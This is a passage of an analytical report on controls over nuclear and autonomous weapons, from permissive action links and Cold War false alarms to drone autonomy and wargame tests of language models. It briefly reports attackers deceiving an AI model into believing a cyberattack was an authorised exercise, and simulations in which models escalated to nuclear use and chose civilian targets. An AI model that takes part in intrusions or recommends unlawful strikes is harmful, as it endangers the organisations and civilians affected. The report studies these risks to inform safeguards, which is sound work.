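His best evidence is a passage from the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977. It does not mention zeros, but it describes a plan to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code, so that the code would arrive only with the launch order. By the command's own account, crews already had what they needed to unlock their missiles before the change. In the denial reported by Nextgov, the military disputes the digits but does not address the more important question of whether crews could unlock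 the missiles themselves.

Blair's charge that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive is weaker. The directive covered weapons in NATO commands, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding about the Minuteman missiles in the United States.

The 1977 change resulted from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. According to Blair, crews had long done this in breach of the two-person rule. Once commanders allowed it, they needed a lock that the officer on watch could not open alone.

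### What a PAL cannot check

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the code. It doesn't check whether an order is wise or lawful, or whether the warning behind it is true. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning from a faulty sensor, the code goes out with the order and the lock opens as designed. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes these devices as "supplements to the administrative controls" over nuclear weapons. People still have to decide who may give the order and what that person must know first.

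No lock on a Minuteman missile protects against a bad decision by the president. Air Force Global Strike Command quotes one of its officers, Captain Tyler Remkus, as saying that the Minuteman system has no single point of failure. That may be true of the equipment, but the president's decision is also part of the system.

Congress has begun to protect the same safeguards from AI. Hays cites a policy statement in the defence act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, the checking of messages from command authorities or the need for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision. These protections help ensure that an order is genuine and that people carry it out, but such an order can still rest on a false alarm.

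### Equivalent locks for drones and AI

Engineers can build four rough equivalents of a PAL into a drone or an AI system. They can require a code before launch, limit the weapon to a set area and time, make its permission expire unless someone renews it, or block an attack until a person confirms it.

| Control | Who holds the key | Communications needed | Resistance to copying and tampering | If contact fails |
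|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Whichever level of command leaders choose | Enough to deliver the code | High: the weapons are few and under guard, and newer ones can disable themselves | Stays off, or stays on if already unlocked |
| Coded activation | Whoever approves the launch | Before launch | Lower: the enemy can recover lost drones | Off before launch, on afterwards |
| Area and time limits | Whoever sets the mission, or the vendor | None in flight, but the drone needs its position and the time | Depends on protecting the software and position data | On inside the limits, off outside |
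| Expiring permission | Whoever can renew it | At each renewal | Depends on a protected clock | On until expiry, then off |
| Enforced confirmation | The operator, or two people | At the moment of attack | Depends on keeping the check out of the AI's reach | Off |

Coded activation is the closest equivalent to a PAL, and it suits weapons that wait for a long time in places their owner does not control. In Operation Spider's Web, requiring a code sent on the day could have prevented an impatient agent, or anyone who found the trucks, from starting the raid early. The code would have had no effect after take-off.

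A shared code is easy to send, but one leak would unlock all 117 drones. With separate codes, a leaked code would unlock only one drone, but the operators would have to match 117 codes correctly on the morning of the attack. Category D PALs use one code for each group of weapons, a compromise that would also work here.

Area limits work even under jamming, because the drone needs no message to follow them. The designer still has to decide what the drone does when it can no longer determine its position. Turning away is equivalent to staying locked. A limit is also only as reliable as its map, and maps may place a disputed border differently.

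It matters who can change the limits. IDGA's *DJI Removes Key Flight Restriction Solution in US* describes how the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, introduced automatic restrictions in 2013 that kept its drones out of certain areas around airports, military bases and other sensitive sites. In January 2025 DJI announced that American users would get a warning instead. That turned a lock into something closer to an order, and DJI didn't need any public authority to agree because it had adopted the restriction voluntarily. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed an amendment to that year's defence bill that would put geofencing of military installations against civil drones into federal law (Slotkin, 2025). Armed forces face the same problem when a supplier controls a setting they rely on, as with Starlink's list of approved terminals.

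An expiring permission limits how long a weapon can act on an old decision. Suppose each permission lasts six hours and headquarters renews it every hour. A drone unit that loses contact then has between five and six hours left. If the jamming lasts eight hours, the unit cannot attack for the last two or three. If the government agrees to a ceasefire just after contact fails, the unit could go on attacking for up to six hours. Cutting the permission to two hours would reduce that danger, but the same jamming would prevent the unit from attacking for six or seven hours. Whoever sets the period has to judge whether a missed attack would be worse than an attack after a ceasefire.

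Expiry can also make up for human failure. In July 2008, three officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while responsible for devices containing Minuteman launch codes. *ICBM Crew Punished*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports the Air Force's statement that the codes had stayed in locked containers and that newer ones had already replaced them. Because the codes had been replaced, a thief could not have used them.

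Enforced confirmation keeps a person in control until the last moment, but a drone that needs it cannot complete an attack after losing its link. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, proposes varying the requirement with the stakes. A system could move or collect sensor data by itself, while a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's approval. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a set time for approval and abort if none came.

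Oktenli's rule works well for attacks, which commanders can usually postpone. It is dangerous for air defence, where aborting lets the incoming missile land. A defensive system whose operators may be out of reach instead needs narrow advance permission to fire.

With AI, it is easy to mistake an order for a lock because both may be software. Telling a language model never to attack without approval is an order, and the model may misread it or be deceived about whether approval exists. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which state-linked attackers persuaded an AI model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations. Oktenli would put the check outside the model, at the point where it acts, and preferably tie the check to hardware the model does not control, so that deceiving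 the model would not by itself unlock anything.

Even a check outside the model can approve the wrong attack if it relies on bad information. A lock that allowed strikes only on military sites would apparently not have protected the school in Minab. Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful operation. The check therefore needs to consider what the system has already done as well as its next action.

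### When a lock is worth the cost

The loss of readiness from a lock depends on how many weapons share the task. Suppose a lock fails to open once in every 50 proper uses. In a raid by 117 drones, two or three would stay on the ground, and the commander might hardly notice. At a base with a single missile launcher, one attack in 50 would meet no defence. The price of a lock, however, matters more for drones. A $100 security module would add a trivial amount to the price of a missile launcher, but between 10 and 17 per cent to that of a drone priced at $600 to $1,000.

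A lock is worth its drawbacks when one unauthorised use could widen the war, when there is time to deliver the unlock code, and when leaders cannot rely on whoever has the weapon to obey. Attack drones waiting near nuclear-capable bombers meet all three conditions. They should need a code from the head of government to launch, and their software should confine them to the approved airfields and hours.

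An order with later review is better than a technical lock when the decision window is short, the harm from a mistake is limited, and the person on the spot may know something the rule's author did not. The prospect of an inquiry gives an officer a reason to respect limits but has no such effect on software, so autonomous systems need technical limits more often than people do.

At the air base, the 80-interceptor limit should remain an order, because the commander may have good reason to exceed it when a second wave arrives. The Thursday deadline should also remain an order, since a lock that closed at 06:00 in the middle of an attack would leave the base undefended. The launchers' software should, however, enforce the ban on firing across the border. The commander can defend the base without doing so, and a mistake there could bring another country into the fighting. If the base also has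 drones that can reach the enemy's launch site, they should stay locked until the government sends a code.

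## Deciding what an automated system may do without asking

A lock can stop a launcher from firing across a border, but someone must still decide whether its software may fire on its own side without a person's approval. Militaries have faced this decision for decades, first with missile-warning computers that could only alert forces, and then with air-defence systems that could also shoot.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

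Early on 9 November 1979, screens in Colorado at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack from the air and space, showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles (National Security Archive). Exercise data had got into the live computer, and NORAD's systems treated the drill as real (UPI, 2019). The computer then automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers intended, according to a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter that the National Security Archive has published.

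Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers at NORAD checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no launch, and called off the alarm within minutes. Anyone who asked another headquarters for confirmation during the alarm could have heard that its screens showed an attack too. But the matching screens didn't confirm an attack, because they all depended on the same computer.

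On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed 200. The command ordered bomber crews to start their engines and told Minuteman crews to be ready for a launch order. But the warning sensors showed nothing, the totals changed without a pattern, and different headquarters saw different numbers. NORAD's duty officers decided after about three minutes that the alarm was false.

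A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. This happened again three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officials resolved the second alarm at a lower level, although some bomber crews had again started their engines.

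A famous story about these alarms may have the wrong date. In the story, a call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was about to telephone the president when the alarm proved false. The National Security Archive once dated the call to the morning of the 1979 alarm, but it later published notes by Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, which suggest that Brzezinski may have confused two alarms.

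Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that automated warnings might mislead again, but that nobody would take "irretrievable actions" on ambiguous computer data, according to Time. The alerts followed that principle, since crews started engines because of what a computer showed but could switch them off again. One weakness of the principle is that Soviet observers who saw American bombers preparing to take off might have begun their own preparations.

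The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which found that Washington might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov, an engineer, knew the system was new and had faults, and he thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack, and the radars later detected nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight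 reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Petrov could not launch anything, and senior officers might have rejected the warning even if he had passed it on as genuine. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave after the Cold War. He guessed that a real attack would involve more than five missiles, though an attack on Soviet command posts might have begun with only a few. But he had the training to question the computer, and his job was to judge the warning as well as forward it.

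In peacetime, even a good warning system should be doubted because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, which makes 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. If a second, independent sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, there will be one confirmed false alarm for each real attack, so even a confirmed warning will be wrong half the time. A warning is more credible in a crisis, when an attack is more likely. A warning computer can measure the strength of a signal, but it can't determine from the signal how likely Washington or Moscow is to start a war.

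### How automatic was Perimeter?

Soviet planners also feared that a real attack would kill everyone who could order a reply. To guard against this, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. In the usual account, the leadership switched it on during a crisis. Sensors then looked for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting the order to fire to the surviving missiles.

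Former Soviet officials disagree about whether the crew had to act. Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, said that it did. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, recalled that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected a proposal for a fully automatic version. But General Varfolomei Korobushin described sensors that could trigger the command rockets by themselves. Yarynich's account is detailed and first-hand, and Surikov's supports it, so it seems more likely that the crew had to act, though no public document settles the matter. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but did not explain how it worked by then.

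Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard because, like pre-delegation, it gave leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Perimeter's conditions were stricter than the clause in the 1959 American instructions that let an Atlantic commander treat lost communications as evidence of an attack. But an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might have met those conditions, and the people in the bunker would have had few ways to find out what had happened.

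### Sagan's two theories of accidents

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used archival records to examine whether organisations can run such systems safely for decades. He compared two theories. High-reliability theorists, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, argued that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. Charles Perrow's more pessimistic normal-accident theory holds that small faults combine unexpectedly in a system whose parts interact in complex ways, and that if the parts are also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Backups can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

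Sagan found considerable evidence for Perrow's theory in the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm at nearby bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They reported a missile heading for Tampa, and NORAD waited for an explosion, but none occurred.

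Safety measures caused some of these incidents, as Perrow's theory predicts. NORAD mistook test data for an attack again 17 years after the New Jersey case, which weakens confidence that organisations learn. But Sagan's evidence can't show how likely an accidental nuclear war was. None of the incidents caused one, and a high-reliability theorist can fairly answer that trained people caught each error in time. The archives show that a record without accidents can hide many near misses, and that a backup helps only if it can fail independently of the main system. A second AI model trained on the same images as the first may make the same mistake.

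### What went wrong on the Vincennes and with Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that a fighter was descending towards them.

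An operator had left an identification sensor pointed at the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The system had also given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for another aircraft, so anyone who asked about the old number could have been given the other aircraft's altitude. The displays did not make it obvious whether a target was climbing or descending. The rules also mattered because, after an Iraqi missile attack killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark in 1987, Washington had encouraged captains to fire before an attacker did. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the USS Sides, had watched the airliner and judged it no threat.

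Iran's leaders called the shoot-down deliberate, taking a mistake in a ship's control room as a sign of American intentions. They accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month, and the belief that America was entering the war may have contributed to the decision.

In the Patriot cases, the software's classification was wrong from the start. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a returning British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment was apparently not working, the battery had no proper link to its headquarters, and its crew had about a minute to react. On 2 April, another Patriot unit's software registered a ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew made the launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and the system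 fired, killing the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

| Case | Machine | Operators | Rules and command |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Tracked the airliner correctly, but reused a track number and displayed altitude poorly | Reported a descent and a military signal | Encouraged captains to fire early |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the classification | Let a battery without a proper link to headquarters fire on it |
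| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | Registered a missile that did not exist | Made the launchers ready without expecting them to fire | Kept automatic fire in use ten days after the Tornado's loss |

All three systems had people at the controls, but that was not enough to prevent errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, helps explain the Tornado shootdown but not the Vincennes shootdown, where the crew would have done better to accept the computer's output.

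Patriot units also saw far more friendly forces than enemy ones. A Pentagon advisory panel noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew up to 41,000 sorties during the campaign. If the software misread one in 10,000, it would have marked about four friendly aircraft as targets. Iraq fired few ballistic missiles in the same period, so an error rate that looked excellent in testing could produce about as many false targets as real ones.

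### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself counts as autonomous, even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected.

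A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that steers itself onto a tank the operator picked is therefore semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. A drone that searches an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a system before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. They check, among other things, that it stays within the intended time and area, that testers have tried it against realistic countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review.

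The exemptions cover a lot of what militaries use. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they select only equipment as targets. The exemptions extend to supervised defence of deployed drones, and to non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons or mines. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office, told reporters that the directive bans no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

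The directive requires every system to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but never defines the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it is unclear what level is appropriate and who will decide. Senior officials decide case by case for the weapons they review. A flexible standard makes some sense, because a person can't judge each shell that a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile but can usually judge whether to bomb a building. But outsiders cannot learn how officials have applied the standard, since the Pentagon refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether any particular weapon had gone through the review process.

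In June 2026 the department said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive requires human judgment, but that judgment can come when someone designs or activates the weapon, and the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and remain controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It does not mention appropriate levels of human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive is publicly known as of early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available.

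A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. That would be an easy way to weaken the United States, and ordinary accident testing might miss the vulnerability.

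CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the update cover software that assigns targets and directs weapons, as well as drones and missiles. This would close a real gap, because if a program picks targets and sends drones to them without asking anyone, it makes little difference which computer made the choice. But CSIS would include any software agent whose actions "can lead to a kill", which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and three senior officials could not review that many systems. A narrower rule would cover software that can select a target and release a weapon at it with no person in between. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the existing categories over replacing them.

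### What drones in Ukraine choose for themselves

The difference between homing in on a chosen target and choosing one matters a great deal in Ukraine, where reports often use "AI drone" for a drone that does either. CSIS estimates that drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and most depend on a radio link that the enemy tries to jam. The link is also likely to fail as the drone reaches its target, because hills and buildings block the signal near the ground.

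Final-approach guidance can steer a drone into its target even if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the video screen, and software then follows that patch of the image. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The pilot still chooses what to attack, so the weapon would be semi-autonomous under the American definition. But the pilot loses the chance to change course in the last few seconds if a child runs into the road or the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance.

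Evidence that drones freely select their targets is thinner. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could find and choose targets by itself. *Defining Autonomy* is inconsistent on this point. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both could be true if the V2U can select targets but still needs people to plan its route and mission, though CSIS does not explain this. The Bakhmut attack described earlier, in which a manufacturer said that AI had identified targets within a selected area, would also count as free selection. Drones therefore routinely guide themselves onto targets that a pilot has marked. They have also selected targets freely, but nobody outside the two armies can say how often.

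Operation Spider's Web shows how fine the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. Drones that found their targets without a communications link might count as semi-autonomous if planners had picked out the particular bombers from a satellite picture of the airfield. If the software had instead been programmed to hit any Tu-95 it detected, it would have been selecting targets, even though Russia would have lost the same aircraft.

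### Where to draw the line

Governments already give defensive systems the most freedom, with good reason, because the attacker sets the deadline. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 km from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds. A gun that can hit it only within the last 2 km has less than seven seconds to do so, which is too short for a captain to approve each burst. Attackers can usually wait for human approval, so they have a weaker case for letting software decide. But defensive systems can also hit the wrong target. The crew of the Vincennes was defending the ship when it shot down an airliner, and the Patriot crews were defending their batteries when they shot down friendly aircraft.

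The Red Cross has urged states since 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would protect a soldier who is trying to surrender from software that can't recognise surrender. It would do much less to prevent escalation, because it wouldn't cover attacks on objects such as warships, radars and nuclear bombers, or on airliners such as Flight 655, which had 290 people aboard.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, would base a weapon's autonomy on where it is used. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat among rubble and civilians. Ramos once ordered fire on a position that radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy's. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. The incident shows how misleading a battlefield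 can be, but it is weaker evidence for relying on human judgment, because a human made the mistake. The sky can also be more complicated than Ramos suggests, as it was over Hormuz and Kuwait.

Limits on area and time are more useful because engineers can build them in and commanders can check them. How much safety they provide depends on what may enter the area, so a system allowed to act for ten minutes is safer over a stretch of empty sea than in an area that an air route crosses.

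Another approach is to let software take only steps that people can reverse. It could move a sensor, wake a crew or jam a drone, but not destroy anything. This approach worked reasonably well with the bomber crews of 1980. However, a step is reversible only if the other side's reaction can be reversed too. Jamming a missile-warning satellite for five minutes does no lasting damage, but the satellite's owner might take the jamming for the start of a nuclear attack.

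The ban on machines launching nuclear weapons has the widest support. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of that decision, and the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would write a similar ban into law. Governments can accept such a ban easily because they give up almost nothing. Shanahan warns that the greater danger may come from AI in intelligence and conventional systems, which could shape what a president believes without the president knowing it. Under the broader American pledge that Hays quotes, a human stays in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as executing it. If officials are to honour the "informing" part, somebody must be able to check the raw sensor data, as NORAD's officers did in 1979.

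### The case for letting machines do more

Large raids can overwhelm people even when each decision is easy. If 120 drones and missiles reach a city's defences within two minutes, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, one operator would need ten minutes to approve them all. The city would need at least five operators working without a pause or a mistake, and the last approvals would probably involve little judgment. It could be safer for someone to check the airspace beforehand and make one careful decision to switch on automatic fire than for operators to rush through each approval.

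Autonomy could also reduce the number of people in danger. *Defining Autonomy* counts three to six people behind each small attack drone in Ukraine and describes the rescue of two American airmen in Iran in April 2026, which took 155 aircraft. It argues that waiting has drawbacks too, because Russia learns from every engagement. Jamming strengthens the argument, since a side that insists on a live link may lose most of its drones.

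The Vincennes shootdown is itself an argument for automation. The ship's computer had the correct altitude, and a simple check of each report against the recorded track could have warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing. But software doesn't need authority to fire in order to do this. A system that flags contradictions, or blocks a shot at an aircraft sending a civilian code until the captain overrides it, would have made use of the computer's data with little downside.

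These are good reasons for automatic defence against missiles and drones, and for guidance onto targets that a person has chosen. They only partly justify letting a drone choose its own targets in an attack. A pilot who marks a parked bomber does not need the drone to look for others. The difficult case is a mobile missile launcher deep behind enemy lines, which may have moved by the time a drone arrives without a communications link. If the launcher has moved, a drone that can't search will miss it. Allowing the search may be worth the risk where few civilians are present, but if the launcher could carry nuclear missiles, a successful attack might be more dangerous than a failed one.

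Whoever activates an automated system should have the authority to approve the most serious target its settings allow it to hit. A junior officer could release drones to search for supply trucks in a small area of the front for 20 minutes. If the permitted targets include nuclear-capable bombers, the head of government should decide. A commander who wants to act without asking a superior can remove the targets they lack the authority to approve.

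At the air base with forty drones approaching, the commander has two minutes to decide, so the software does not need to open fire as soon as the radar detects something. Automatic fire makes more sense within the last 4 km, which the drones cross in 80 seconds. The software should not identify them by speed alone, because a light aircraft can also fly at 180 km/h. It should need a camera or a second sensor to confirm that the target is a drone, and the commander should switch on automatic fire only after checking that no friendly flight is due. Even then, a camera might not distinguish the enemy's drones from the twelve reconnaissance drones returning with jammed links. If the commander cannot account for those twelve, he or she must choose between losing some of them and keeping automatic fire off during the attack.

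## Testing language models that advise in a crisis

Software with no authority to fire can still affect whether a war widens, because its advice shapes the options a commander sees. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses large language models to draft operations plans and try out courses of action, starting with the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

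Real crises are too rare to test how a model would advise in one, so researchers have models play national leaders in invented crises and record their choices.

### How a simulated crisis works

The researchers have each model lead a country with a history, aims and armed forces, and choose its actions from a fixed list. A program collects the models' choices, works out the consequences and starts the next turn. The researchers score each action by how escalatory it is. They repeat the game because a model's output is partly random, so the same crisis can end differently each time.

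*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used an early version of this design. In each run, eight copies of one model each led a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times. On the escalation scale, a peaceful action scored −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60.

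Escalation rose at the start with all five models, and none showed a statistically clear decline afterwards. Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without safety training, which chose them for about 7 per cent of its actions.

The average score can hide the most dangerous choices, because 30 peaceful actions cancel out one nuclear strike. In the games that began without a conflict, Meta's Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average score, 4.4, but occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and never used them.

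### One turn of a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a tournament at King's College London between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models led fictional nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns, with both sides moving at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender, scored at −95, to strategic nuclear war, scored at 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

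The table follows turn 19 of a game with a 20-turn limit. Payne had told each government that its enemy meant to overthrow it.

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Each model assessed the crisis and its opponent. GPT-5.2 was losing territory and had almost no time left. |
| Forecast | Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch an all-out conventional attack (100). |
| Signal | GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign (725). Gemini could not see this until the next turn. |
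| Action | GPT-5.2 chose the same campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets". |
| Scoring | The rules gave territory to the side with the more escalatory action and reduced both sides' forces. |
| Accident | Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than intended. This one rose three steps, to strategic nuclear war (1,000). |

Gemini had some reason for its forecast. On the previous turn, GPT-5.2 had announced a nuclear threat and then fought with conventional forces.

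### What the deadlines changed

Nine of Payne's games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn maximum, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak on the escalation scale was 175 in open-ended games, the level for moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in games with a deadline, which is between the levels for a threat against cities and a final warning. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

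The change is large enough to worry anyone who has tested a model only without time pressure. But the deadlines came with different scenarios. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. The rules also made restraint a losing strategy, because the side that escalated further gained territory.

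All three models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, but only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear actions.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, made up 7 per cent of actions. Because neither side made a concession, the tournament could not show how a model would respond to one. That is a serious gap, since concessions helped to end the Cuban missile crisis.

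### Choosing civilian targets

Drinkall examined whom GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 attacked, as well as how far they escalated, in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. All three breached the law of armed conflict by selecting civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, almost four times Gemini's 0.90.

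The models also accepted more harm as the fighting went on. Drinkall's average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with only one question would miss this increase. On a real staff, a lawyer and a no-strike list might have caught many of these targets. The tests used off-the-shelf models, but the results show how much a staff might have to catch.

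### Asking the same question five times

The largest recent test uses short questions instead of a long game. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The researchers come from CSIS and Scale AI. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the results because it is one of the companies building Thunderforge, but the team published its scenarios and the models' answers for others to check.

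In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to choose between recommending no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

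The models often contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a new order.

| Model | Gave the same answer all five times | Gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
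| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

DeepSeek might recommend a nuclear threat to one staff officer and a diplomatic protest to another who asked the same question a minute later. But consistency alone does not make a model safe, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added wording did. On average, the models gave nuclear answers 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2, but had no clear effect on most models.

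These results look much less escalatory than Payne's, in which 95 per cent of games included tactical nuclear use. This is partly because longer games give players more chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The live opponent, the deadlines and the rewards for escalation probably explain much of the remaining difference.

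### Putting experts and models through the same crisis

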